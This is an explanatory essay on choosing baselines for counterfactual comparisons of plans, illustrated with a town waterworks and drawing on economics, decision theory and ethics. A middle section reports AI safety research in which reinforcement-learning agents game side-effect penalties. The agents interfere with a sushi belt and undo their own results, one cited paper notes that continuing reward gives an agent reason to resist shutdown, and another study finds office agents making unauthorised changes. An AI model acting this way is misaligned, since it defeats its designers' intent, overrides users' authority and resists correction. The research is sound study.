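# Counterfactual comparisons when your own plan changes the baseline

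## Comparing states and comparing plans

A counterfactual comparison contrasts what would happen if an actor did one thing with what would happen if it did another. People make such comparisons whenever they choose an action for its results. Economists have rules for making them well when appraising public projects, as do philosophers in decision theory (the study of what it is rational to choose) and statisticians estimating the effect of a treatment. The comparison is easiest when a choice leaves most of the world unchanged. It is harder when the actor plans to replace a large part of its situation with something better, because such a plan takes time, requires sacrifices along the way and can change the facts that made it attractive.

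An imaginary town has an old waterworks whose service is worth 100 a year to the residents, in whatever unit the town council uses to add up health, convenience and money. A new waterworks would give service worth 130 a year, but building it would take four years, during which the service would be worth only 60 a year. The council looks twelve years ahead from the day building would start.

A councillor correctly points out that 130 a year is more than 100. This is a *state comparison*, which ranks two conditions of the world without considering how to get from one to the other. The difference would still be 30 a year if building took forty years. To decide whether to build, the council needs a *plan comparison*, which ranks the courses of events that would follow over time from each of its options. If it builds, the town spends four years at 60 before reaching 130. If it doesn't, the town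 carries on with the old works and whatever happens to them. A colleague can therefore agree that the new works would be better and still consistently think the town shouldn't build them.

An *option* is something the actor can adopt at will, now, such as voting tonight to sign a building contract. A *plan* is a series of choices spread over time, so the council cannot make all of them tonight. The *counterfactual* is what would happen, or would have happened, if the actor acted differently. A *baseline* is the course of events that serves as the comparison for a plan's results. *Interim cost* is what the actor loses between starting the plan and reaching the state it aims at, which for the town means the years of poor service.

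In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase attacked the habit of arguing from states. He complained that his colleagues compared an unregulated economy with some kind of ideal world. Showing that the ideal world is better takes very little analysis, and the result hardly bears on policy, since nobody has found out how to get there. He gave the example of a driver who stops at a red light to avoid a fine, though no other car is in sight. If he drove through, he would arrive sooner and nobody would be hurt, so total output would rise. But abolishing the fines might not raise total output, because it would also change what every other driver does at every other crossing, and no available policy would produce this one driver's gain alone.

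Coase's example of a smoking factory shows the same mistake with numbers. The smoke does $100 of damage a year to a district, and a device costing $90 a year would stop it. A tax equal to the damage would make the owner install the device, and the town would seem to gain $10 a year. But if the neighbours could avoid the damage for $40 a year, by moving or taking precautions, the town would do better by $50 a year if the factory went on smoking and the neighbours adjusted. The town is better off with the device than with the damage, but installing the device is still not the best plan. Coase wanted economists to compare the total effects of alternative arrangements, including the costs of running each arrangement and of moving to it.

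Political philosophers have a weaker test for proposed states, which is whether they are feasible. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* defines a feasible state, roughly, as one we could bring about. Wiens (2014) holds that a state is feasible only if people could realise it with the money, technology and other means they have. The new waterworks may well pass this test, since the town has the money and can hire the engineers, but the council still does not know whether to build.

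### Before and after, with and without

Coase advised starting from the actual situation and asking whether a change would leave things better or worse in total than they were originally. This is slightly imprecise, because the original situation might not have lasted even without the change. Economists who appraise projects now insist on comparing the world *with* the project to the world *without* it, and they consider comparing the world *before* to the world *after* a beginner's error.

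In *Thinking like an economist 24* (2007), a post on his site Pannell Discussions, David Pannell of the University of Western Australia considers a proposal for research to breed better wheat for a region. Yields there average 1.5 tonnes a hectare and should reach 2.0 by 2020 with the research. A before-and-after comparison puts the gain at 0.5 tonnes. But other groups' breeding work might raise yields to 1.8 without the project, which leaves a gain of 0.2 tonnes in 2020. That figure still compares two states at a single date, so Pannell compares the paths of yields over time with and without the project, taking the difference in every year. When he averages those differences and discounts them at 5%, so that later gains count for less, the research is worth the equivalent of 0.06 tonnes a hectare per year, about an eighth of the before-and-after figure.

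A before-and-after comparison can also understate a project's benefit. If disease or pesticide resistance were going to reduce yields, a project that held them at 1.5 would show no gain, even though it prevented a substantial loss. For the council, the "before" figure is the 100 that residents enjoy today. It is also the "without" figure only if the old works would keep giving 100 for twelve years.

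People still use before-and-after comparisons because they are easy to make, since nobody has to predict the "before". In the post *Ranking environmental projects 3*, Pannell notes that someone judging a project in advance must predict the values both with and without it, since both lie in the future. Even after the act, much uncertainty often remains about what would have happened otherwise, according to the EA Forum's *Counterfactual reasoning*. Evaluators of anti-poverty programmes sometimes survey participants at the start and again at the end, and use the first survey in place of a comparison group. The *Handbook on Poverty and Inequality* rates this method as rarely satisfactory because it lacks a proper counterfactual.

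So the with-and-without comparison replaces an observed number with a guess. A guess at the right quantity is usually more useful than an exact figure for the wrong one, but people who want the project can bias the guess in its favour. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising public spending, therefore requires officials to describe "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue, fairly and reasonably. Exaggerating the costs of business as usual makes government action look too attractive, and understating them makes it look too unattractive. Business as usual also "does not mean doing nothing", since firms, households and public bodies would go on pursuing their aims with the money they have. In the town, engineers would patch the old pumps and some residents would buy filters.

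The same guidance separates *deadweight*, the outcomes that would have happened anyway, from *additionality*, the outcomes that the intervention causes. Part of the deadweight may be other people's work. For example, a private water company might have built the waterworks if the council had not, so the council could claim little of the improvement as its own doing. The EA Forum calls this replaceability. The guidance also advises officials to give the full value of each option instead of setting business as usual to zero. For the waterworks, that means writing down 100 and 130 as well as +30, so that anyone can see what the town already has and might lose.

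The same temporary loss can look more or less acceptable depending on what people expect to happen without the plan. In the study of revolutions, the "transition trough" is the fall in ordinary people's living standards after the break with the old order and before the new one works. According to *Interrogations #8. Ruptural Transformation*, notes from a sociology seminar, two revolutions would not have happened without the world wars, and war dramatically changes both the problem of the trough and what people can reasonably expect of the future. A trough that nobody would accept when wages are rising may seem bearable to people who expect ruin anyway.

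The Inter-American Development Bank calls establishing the counterfactual the most fundamental question in cost-benefit analysis. There is no single answer, because analysts can choose between rival baselines. Assuming very poor outcomes without a project can make the project look better than it is. *Benchmarking in water project analysis* examines this bias in water planning.

### Holding the past fixed

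Comparing "with" and "without" requires a rule for working out what each would look like. The usual rule is to take the world as it stands at the moment of acting, change only the act, and then run events forward under the ordinary laws of cause and effect. The reference site Arbital describes the rule in almost these terms. It belongs to causal decision theory, the view that the rational choice depends on what each act would bring about.

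Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, motivates the rule with an American football coach. Pete Carroll watches the tape of a championship game that his team lost when its opponents intercepted a pass on its last offensive play. He can ask what would have followed if he had called a running play. He can also ask what would have had to go differently earlier in the game for him to call one, which philosophers call "backtracking" because it reasons from an act to its causes. Following only the effects of his choice will help him call better plays, because it leaves the circumstances as they were and he may face similar ones again. Backtracking won't help him do this.

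Stern also uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the two ways of reasoning give opposite answers. A court may order an execution (U). If it does, a captain signals (C). Each of two executioners, X and Y, fires if and only if the captain signals, and either shot kills the prisoner (D). With 1 for "happens" and 0 for "does not", the equations are:

C = U, X = C, Y = C, D = max{X, Y}

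Suppose the court gave the order and the prisoner is dead, and we ask whether he would have lived if X had held his fire. Someone who backtracks reasons that X would have held his fire only if there had been no signal, in which case Y would not have fired either and the prisoner would have lived. Under the usual rule, we set X to 0, cut the link between the captain and X, and leave everything else alone. The captain still signals, Y still fires, and the prisoner still dies (D = 1). X needs this second answer if he is wondering whether he can save the prisoner by lowering his rifle.

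Arbital's *Causal decision theories* illustrates a related difference in ordinary English with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, given that Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" implies that a second assassin was standing by, which most people doubt. Someone weighing an act needs the "would have" kind of conditional.

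Philosophers disagree about what exactly it means to "change only the act". In 1979 David Lewis proposed ranking imagined worlds by their similarity to the actual one. The first priority is to avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, the second is to maximize the region in which the facts match perfectly, and the third is to avoid even small local violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. Stern reports James Woodward's objections that these criteria are too unclear to give definite verdicts and that nobody has shown why people should use them. Many philosophers now define the change as an intervention of the kind made on X. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, would keep fixed everything the decision does not causally affect, which includes the past and also future events such as next year's rainfall.

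The rule does not hold the odds fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that if he is going to pass his exam, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying makes it likelier. The value of studying is an average over what might follow, weighted by the probabilities that hold *if he studies*:

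EU(study) = P(pass if study) × U(study and pass) + P(fail if study) × U(study and fail)

Causal decision theorists disagree about how much an act determines. According to Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, the earliest versions of the theory assume that each option has a definite outcome, while Lewis and Brian Skyrms assume only that each option has definite chances of different outcomes. The second assumption is more sensible for a building project.

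### When the actor is part of what it predicts

The rule is easy to apply when the act comes from outside the system, as when an experimenter flips a switch. But a council's vote results from the council's own beliefs, budget worries and quarrels, which will still be there next year.

*Why would you do that?* (Schwarz 2019), a blog post by a defender of causal decision theory, shows why this is awkward. Suppose you fear heights and stay away from a cliff edge. To judge the alternative, you have to imagine yourself walking to the edge, and the result depends on why you go. If you go because you are no longer afraid, the walk looks pleasant, and the theory wrongly recommends it, as though you could switch off your fear. If you are as afraid as ever and go because of some glitch in your brain, you would turn round at once, puzzled, and look for a doctor, which isn't the situation you meant to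 evaluate either. A mixture of the two cases has both problems.

The council has the same trouble in a milder form. Suppose it is lukewarm about the new works. If it pictures a council keen enough to vote yes, it will predict steady funding because it has imagined more enthusiasm than it has. Picturing its present self voting yes by accident will instead lead it to predict a cancelled contract. A reader of Schwarz's post suggested assuming that your beliefs and desires stay as they are, that you act for some reason, though perhaps not your strongest one, and that you keep acting on that reason until the act is complete. Schwarz replied by asking about acts for which you have no reason at all. That is a fair question, but the suggestion seems good enough for a council that has reasons on both sides. The suggestion still leaves open how far one act extends, and four years of building is a long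 time to assume that a motive lasts.

Philosophers disagree about whether an actor can predict its own choice while making it. Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so someone who is still deciding has no degree of belief about what she will do. James Joyce answers that she can assign probabilities to her own acts as she can to any other event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem is with the usual way of measuring those probabilities, by the bets she would accept, because a bet on her own act may make her more or less likely to perform it.

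The comparison is harder when other people think as you do. Imagine two psychological twins in separate rooms, each choosing whether to cooperate. Whatever the other does, each does better by refusing, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Neither choice causes the other, so under the usual rule each twin holds the other's choice fixed and refuses. LessWrong's *Causal decision theory* disagrees, arguing that reasoners similar enough to reach the same conclusion should use counterfactuals that reflect their similarity. Proponents of this view grant that there is still no formal account of those counterfactuals. The town's choice involves no such twin, and the usual rule will do for most of what follows.

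The limit on what an actor controls matters more to the council. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that an actor can directly rank only options it could adopt at will. On this view, nobody can adopt a sequence of choices at will, because each choice must be made when its time comes, and a sequence is rational if the choices in it are. Some critics of causal decision theory rely on a rival principle for sequences. Under either principle, the council can vote tonight but cannot finish the building tonight, so it has to predict what it will do later along with everything else.

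Even a good forecast has to allow for how the plan changes the comparison behind it. The town will have years of poor service during construction before anyone gets better water. The council, its successors, the contractors and the residents will respond to the project, and some may exploit its rules, as the UK government warns can happen when a scheme sets targets or pays by results. The decision, or a published forecast of it, may change the odds of success, for instance if skilled staff leave the old works when they hear it will close. In some cases a decision can undermine the reasons for making it. Living with the new supply may change what residents value in a water service, and so change what the figures 100 and 130 should be. And if the builders dismantle the old pumps to make room, they damage the town's *fallback*, meaning what it can still return to if it abandons the plan partway.

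## Choosing the baseline

The council knows what the new waterworks would give over twelve years, but it has not decided what to compare that with. Four years of service worth 60 and eight years worth 130 come to

4 × 60 + 8 × 130 = 1,280

The plan's gain is this total minus what the baseline yields over the same period. A councillor who assumes that service would stay at today's 100 gets a baseline of 1,200, so building gains 80. The town's engineers object that the old works is wearing out. Even with their usual patching, they expect service worth 100 in the first year and 5 less in each later year, for a total of 870, so building gains 410. Then a resident asks why the town can't overhaul the old works. An overhaul would give service worth 110 a year after allowing for its cost, for a total of 1,320, so building loses 40 compared with overhauling.

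| What the council compares building with | Twelve-year total | Gain from building |
|---|---|---|
| Service steady at 100 | 1,200 | +80 |
| Service falling by 5 a year from 100 | 870 | +410 |
| Old works overhauled, service at 110 | 1,320 | −40 |

All three sums are right, and supporters and opponents of the plan could each quote one honestly. On these figures, though, the council should not build, because the overhaul is better. It can see this from any baseline, provided it compares *every* option with the same one. If V(build) and V(overhaul) are the two totals and B is the baseline's total, then

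[V(build) − B] − [V(overhaul) − B] = V(build) − V(overhaul) = −40

and B drops out. Against the failing works, building gains 410 and overhauling gains 450. Against a steady 100, the gains are 80 and 120. The baseline can mislead the council when somebody has left an option off the list, for example if it votes yes or no on building with the failing works as the only alternative.

### Which baseline for which question

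The councillor's steady 100 is a *starting-state baseline*, which holds the world fixed as it was when the actor began. It requires no forecast and shows how far things have moved since then, which the council needs to know if it has promised residents better water than they have today. Like any before-and-after comparison, it can't separate the plan's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

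The engineers' forecast is an *inaction baseline*, the world as it would have developed if the actor had never acted. It is useful for measuring the effects of the whole plan. A *stepwise baseline* is the world as it would develop if the actor did nothing now, given what it has already done. The two are identical on the night of the vote because the council has not started. Two years into construction, the inaction baseline still has a shabby but working waterworks, while the stepwise baseline has a building site. The stepwise baseline isolates the effect of the next decision, so it suits an actor reconsidering a plan partway through.

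The overhaul is the *best available alternative*, which is what the council needs for choosing. The gain of an option a against it is

V(a) − max V(a′), taken over all the other options a′

and this is positive only if a beats everything else the council could do.

Falling short of the best alternative is not the same as doing damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make this point about AI systems. Theorists often measure how far an agent (a system that chooses actions) falls below the best achievable result, and that measure cannot separate a harmful agent from a merely imperfect one. The three researchers draw the line at the value the world would have with no agent deployed. Write H(π) for the course of events under a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, H(∅) for the course of events without the agent, and r for the value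 people place on a course of events. Then, with E for an average over what the designer is unsure of,

baseline value = E[ r(H(∅)) ]

best-case value = E[ max over π of E[ r(H(π)) | the facts ] ]

The maximum is inside the outer average, so the best policy can differ depending on the facts. An actor who is unsure of the facts cannot count on doing as well as that average. The council would set itself the same impossible standard if it compared the new works with the scheme it would have picked had it known the next twelve years' rainfall. By the no-agent standard, building is beneficial on the engineers' forecast, even though it is the wrong choice.

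A result can fall below the baseline value without being a catastrophe, as when a robot knocks over a vase. To grade bad results, Marklund and colleagues also use the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what people want, which is usually far lower than the baseline value. An agent that takes the world most of the way down to that level has undone most of what past human effort achieved.

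Totals can hide people who lose. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm one person at a time, by comparison with another action instead of with inaction. Suppose action a does better than a′ on average, and let Y(a) be the result for a given person. The harm rate is the probability that a is nonetheless worse for someone in circumstances x:

HR(x; a, a′) = Pr( Y(a) < Y(a′) | x )

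The overhaul is better than building by 40 in total. But if no pumps except new ones could lift water properly to the houses on the hill, the people who live there would still be worse off with the overhaul.

### Sushi and a vase

Programmers who train artificial agents have to write the baseline down exactly, so their work contains the clearest account of what can go wrong with each one. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A robot that earns reward for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase in its path. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for disturbing the world:

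reward for the task − β × d(sₜ; s′ₜ)

Here sₜ is the actual state of the world at time t, s′ₜ is the baseline state, d measures the distance between them and β sets the weight of the penalty. The baselines are

- starting state: s′ₜ = s₀
- inaction: s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾
- stepwise: s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾

where the number in brackets is the time from which the agent does nothing.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried all three baselines in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. They combined each baseline with three ways of measuring distance. All three measures concern what the agent could still do. Let R(x; y) be a number between 0 and 1 for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. *Unreachability* is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. *Relative reachability* checks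 every possible state s and averages the losses:

average over s of max( R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

A later version of the paper added *attainable utility*, a measure proposed by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It replaces the states with a set of arbitrary goals and averages the change in how well the agent could pursue each goal.

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, agents trained on relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, so the agent reduced its penalty by preventing the meal. This behavior is called *interference*.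 With either of the other baselines, the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too. The agent therefore received no penalty for the meal and left the sushi on the belt.

Unreachability did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent could never return to the starting state. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

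In the second world, a vase on the belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it. The agent gets a reward of 50 for removing it and has twenty steps. With the inaction baseline, several of the penalties produced an agent that took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks in that baseline, so an intact vase counted as a disturbance for as long as it stayed intact. This is *offsetting*, where the agent undoes its own result to get closer to the baseline. No penalty with the starting-state or stepwise baseline produced offsetting. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by reversing it later.

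The distance measure also mattered. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline produced offsetting when R counted slow-to-reach states as partly out of reach. The offsetting disappeared when R recorded only whether the agent could reach a state at all, because the agent could always put the vase back and so received no penalty for moving it. In another world, where the agent had to push a box out of its way, unreachability failed with every baseline. The agent could not restore the starting position whichever way it pushed the box, so it received the same penalty for moving the box aside as for jamming it permanently into a corner.

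These experiments are small. The researchers tuned β separately for each penalty and gave the agents a perfect simulator of what would happen if the agents did nothing, which no council has. The experiments show that the bad incentives exist and how they arise, but not how often they would matter in a larger setting. But an official whose job is to keep a river exactly as it was on the day she took office could plausibly stop the farmers upstream from changing their crops.

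The baseline is one cause of offsetting. Another is that the agent was rewarded once, for lifting the vase, and got nothing for keeping it intact. The waterworks calculation avoids this problem because it counts the value of the service every year, so a council that went back to the old pumps after the opening ceremony would reduce its total by at least 30 a year. A mayor who gets credit only for the ceremony is in a position closer to the agent's.

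### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline seemed to perform best in the 2018 experiments, but it handles delayed effects poorly. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will soon break even if the agent does nothing more, so the broken vase becomes part of the baseline. Researchers address this with *inaction rollouts*. They predict what would happen if the agent did nothing after its latest action, and what would happen if it had done nothing instead of that action. The agent is then penalized for the difference as soon as it drops the vase.

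Rollouts don't help when the task itself requires an action with a bad delayed effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the agent never leaves the house and the vase stays whole, so closing the door reduces the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended comparing with inaction from the start, reversing their earlier preference.

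Closing the door is offsetting too, since it undoes something the agent did. It is desirable because the agent opened the door only to go shopping, whereas keeping the vase on the conveyor belt from breaking was the whole purpose of the task. Similarly, when contractors dig up streets to lay new water pipes, the town wants them to repair the streets but leave the pipes in place. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of undoing and the stepwise baseline encourages neither, because both lack information about the project's purpose.

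Krakovna and colleagues suggested putting that information in the reward function, so that the agent receives reward in every state where the task remains done. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raised three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the harm that comes with completing the task. Second, many tasks have no clear point at which they are done. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. The paper concluded that the field needed a new baseline that would prevent bad offsetting while still allowing the good kind.

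Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider a compromise based on time. The agent picks a whole course of action for a fixed period and compares it with doing nothing from the start of that period. Within the period, it has a reason to clean up after itself, but it has no reason to reverse changes made long before. Reversing those changes could do serious harm, because other people may since have made decisions that rely on them. By the tenth year, for example, people will have built houses along the pipes. The compromise still misses any effect that arrives after the period ends, and a longer period brings back the unwanted offsetting.

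No actor can trace the delayed effects of an action indefinitely. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger could change the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, so that a different child is born. Lindner and colleagues add that in such a sensitive world every action looks like a huge disturbance compared with inaction. An agent penalized for all these effects will either do nothing or, if its designers weaken the penalty, do damage that is penalized the same as a change in the weather. The sensible limit is to count only the effects that somebody could predict, at the level of detail people care about.

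The 2020 paper also has a formal test for interference. It uses a bonus for keeping future tasks possible, which in a world without chance gives the same incentives as the relative reachability penalty. Set the reward for the task to zero, so that only the bonus remains. Let W(π) be the total bonus from following policy π and let π₀ be the default policy, such as doing nothing. There is an incentive to interfere if, for some π,

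W(π) > W(π₀)

If an agent would depart from the default even with no task to do, something other than the task gives it an incentive to do so. The researchers proved that in a world without chance, their bonus never creates this incentive if it filters out tasks that would have become impossible anyway. In the sushi world, a neural-network version interfered 0.64 times per episode without the filter and 0.05 times with it. The council could apply the same test to its own rules by asking whether the town's way of judging officials would still give them a reason to meddle if the new works didn't improve the water.

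Chance makes the baseline harder to define. Suppose a person walking into a room has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop the person when that was going to happen, or break the vase itself when it wasn't. Krakovna and colleagues would therefore like to compare each result with what would have happened *on that occasion*, not with an average, though they don't know how to do this outside a simulation. The average is good enough for choosing between plans. If the council thinks the old works are equally likely to hold steady or to decline, building has an expected gain of (80 + 410) / 2 = 245 over leaving them alone. To say afterwards what building achieved, the council would have to know which of the two would have happened if it hadn't built.

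### When doing nothing is unsafe

A driver who does nothing on a motorway will crash. Lindner and colleagues use this case to argue that inaction is a poor baseline for any task that needs continuous control. The stepwise baseline has the bigger problem, because at every moment it assumes that the driver lets go of the wheel. Inaction from the start also fails if the agent takes over from a human when the car is already moving. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed in their own work that, on a winding road, an agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash.

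They proposed following the road as a better default, but admitted that such a default is hard to define for tasks in general. In their 2020 paper, they also defend bad defaults up to a point. They argue that the baseline should represent what happens without the agent, so that the agent isn't penalized for things it didn't cause, and that it need not be safe. Lindner and colleagues, by contrast, want the baseline to be safe. In practice, the right baseline depends on whether the actor is already responsible for keeping something going. If a passer-by does nothing about the waterworks, it keeps running, but if the council's engineers did nothing, the taps would soon run dry and almost any plan would look good by comparison. The council's baseline therefore has to be business as usual, including patching.

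An agent that stays close to a sound default can still behave badly. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which still uses the stepwise baseline, describes a gridworld based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. In one version, an agent with a penalty for side effects left the vat whole and rescued the trapped person at a rate of 0.003. Adding a reward for the other person's welfare raised the rate to 0.998. The penalty alone kept the agent close to what would have happened in its absence, which was that the person stayed in the vat.

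Some recent work on language-model agents uses what the user authorised as the baseline, instead of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), by researchers at Macao Polytechnic University and elsewhere, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It counted every change the user had not authorised, apart from minor bookkeeping, as collateral damage. For example, an agent might cancel a whole series of meetings when the user asked it to cancel one. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. This count is much easier to check because it doesn't require a forecast of what would have happened otherwise, but it measures obedience to instructions rather than harm, as the paper acknowledges.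 For the town, the equivalent would be to ask whether the council had a mandate for each thing it did, which would not show whether it built the right waterworks.

### Harm, and the person who would have done it anyway

Ethics has its own version of the baseline problem. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the counterfactual comparative account of harm, on which an event is overall harmful for someone if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than she is as a result of it. Carlson (2018) gives a version that also covers benefits, for which "worse off" replaces "better off". The baseline is whatever would have happened instead, which may or may not involve the actor doing nothing.

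The main objection is *pre-emption*. Suppose that, in the case of the two executioners, only X shoots, but Y would have killed the prisoner a moment later if X had not. The prisoner is therefore no worse off for X's shot, so on this account X has not harmed the man he killed. The account also has an *omission* problem, because it can count a failure to help as harm. If a rich resident could have bought everyone in town a water filter and didn't, they are all worse off than if she had, yet it seems odd to say that she harmed the whole town.

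Daniel Immerman replies by changing the baseline. On his "worse than nothing" account, you harm someone if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing at all. This handles the case of an actor who is his own backup. If X would otherwise have used his pistol, his rifle shot still harms the prisoner, because the prisoner would have lived had X done nothing. The account seems to help less when the backup is Y, who would fire if X did nothing. Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that the account also fails when someone does several things at once. The coffee in the car suggests why such cases are difficult. A driver who steers with one hand and throws a bottle at his passenger with the other leaves the passenger better off than if he had done nothing, since the car would have crashed.

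Others keep the original baseline and change what they compare with it. Derek Parfit and, more recently, Neil Feit have held that events can harm someone together when none of them does so alone. If X had not fired and Y had not been standing ready, the prisoner would have lived, so the two together harm him. This gives the right answer about the prisoner, but it includes Y, who never fired, in the group that harmed him. *What it means for an event to harm* defends the view that an event harms a person by causing her to be worse off than she was before. The prisoner was alive and X's shot caused his death, so X harmed him whatever Y would have done. This view is the ethical counterpart of the starting-state baseline and has a similar weakness, since it makes it harder to explain what is wrong with blocking an improvement that someone was about to receive.

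The dispute is still open. Hanna defends the counterfactual account against both objections, but De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that the defence fails. She thinks both problems arise because our judgements of harm rely on unstated views about well-being that the account leaves out. One could also call an act harmful only in comparison with a named alternative, but Carlson tentatively doubts that this helps much. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that the counterfactual account wrongly judges every act by the same criterion, when a situation raises particular questions and only some alternatives are relevant to them.

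Something like Thieme's view seems right for plans, because deciding what to do and assigning blame call for different comparisons. Suppose digging for the new works would dry up a farmer's spring, which a quarry is certain to drain next month anyway. When the council decides whether to dig, the spring should count for almost nothing, because the farmer will lose it either way. But if the council digs and the farmer asks for compensation, the quarry is a poor excuse for refusing to pay him. Likewise, the council may deserve thanks for building the works even if a private company would otherwise have built them.

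### Setting the baseline in advance

Whoever chooses the baseline can choose one that flatters their plan. Sellers of carbon credits, for example, can claim more credits if they predict higher emissions without their project. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes a simple safeguard in a scheme for pricing the risks of AI agents' actions. For each action, a contract specifies in advance the "do nothing" action to compare it with, and the agent's operator cannot replace it after seeing the price. The council could do something similar by publishing the engineers' forecast and the terms of the overhaul before anyone calculates the figures for the new works. It should still be able to correct the forecast if the pumps turn out to be in better or worse shape than the engineers thought, as long as it publishes the old figure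 beside the new one.

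## Counting the costs of getting there

Once the council has published a baseline, it can set the plan against it year by year. Take the councillor's baseline, a service held at 100. During the four years of building, residents are 40 a year worse off than they would have been, and in each of the eight years after that they are 30 a year better off. With dₜ for the difference in year t, these add up to the same gain of 80 as before:

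sum of dₜ = 4 × (−40) + 8 × 30 = +80

The plan's running total is −160 when the new works opens at the start of year 5, −10 after year 9 and +20 after year 10, so the plan breaks even in year 10. This date is easy to confuse with opening day, when residents start getting better water but the plan is still 160 behind.

Adding up the years treats good water in year 12 as worth exactly as much as good water next year. Discounting, which Pannell applied to the wheat yields, instead divides each year's difference by a factor that grows with the delay:

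present value = sum of dₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here r is the discount rate. A council might discount later gains because the money could have earned a return elsewhere, or because something may go wrong before the gains come, such as a flood or the closure of the town's main employer. It is harder to justify discounting people's health just because they will enjoy it later, so a council that adds health, convenience and money together should explain which reason it relies on.

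| Discount rate | Present value over twelve years | Year in which the plan breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +80.0 | 10 |
| 5% | +17.7 | 11 |
| 7% | +1.2 | 12 |
| 8% | −5.8 | 13, if the works is still running |

The present value changes sign at a discount rate of about 7.2%, so two officials who agree on all the engineering details could give opposite advice because one uses 7% and the other 8%. The rate matters this much because all the plan's losses come first. The result also depends on the twelve-year limit, which the council picked for convenience. At 8%, a thirteenth year of good service would change the present value from −5.8 to +5.3. Since both numbers are debatable, the council should publish the result for several values of each.

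The total also doesn't show how gains and losses are divided among residents. If all residents share the service equally, anyone who dies or moves away before year 10 is worse off under the plan, while a family that arrives on opening day gets eight years of better water without the earlier losses. The council could shift some of the burden to later residents by borrowing to deliver bottled water during construction and repaying the loan from their bills. That might barely change the total, but it would matter a great deal to an eighty-year-old who may not live to year 10.

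### If the council gives up halfway

So far the council always finishes the job. Suppose instead that it abandons the plan after year 4, when the builders have already dismantled some of the old pumps, so that the fallback gives a service worth 80 a year. The town has then lost 40 a year for four years and loses 20 a year for the next eight, which makes 320. If p is the probability of completion, building has a positive expected gain only if

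p × 80 − (1 − p) × 320 > 0

so p must be above 320/400, or 80%. More generally, a plan that gains G if completed and loses L if abandoned needs a completion probability above L / (G + L). The waterworks needs such a high one because failure costs four times what success brings.

Protecting the fallback can help as much as improving the plan. If the builders left the old pumps intact and the town could return to 100, abandoning the plan would lose only 160, and the required probability of completion would fall to two thirds. At a 75% chance of completion, the expected result would rise from −20 to +20, before subtracting the cost of keeping the pumps. Discounting raises the required probability because it shrinks the later gains more than the early losses. At a 5% discount rate, with the fallback at 80, the plan needs about a 93% chance of completion.

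Those probabilities are harder to reach than they may sound. A project that faces four yearly budget votes, each with an independent 94% chance of passing, has only a 78% chance of surviving them all. The calculation also applies only on the night of the first vote, because a council deciding in year 4 whether to continue would leave out the losses it can no longer avoid.

### Why people might refuse a system they prefer

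In *Material Interests, Class Compromise, and the Transition to Socialism* (1980), the political scientist Adam Przeworski applied this kind of reasoning to a much larger change, considering why workers in rich capitalist countries might not support socialism. According to Kenworthy's *Transition costs*, Przeworski tried to estimate what the transition would cost those workers and concluded that the cost was large enough to be a serious deterrent.

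The argument holds even if workers understand their own interests. A worker may firmly believe that she would live better under socialism than under capitalism (a state comparison), but also expect the change to disrupt production and lower her standard of living for some years. If those years are bad enough, or if she will retire before conditions improve, she does better by keeping capitalism.

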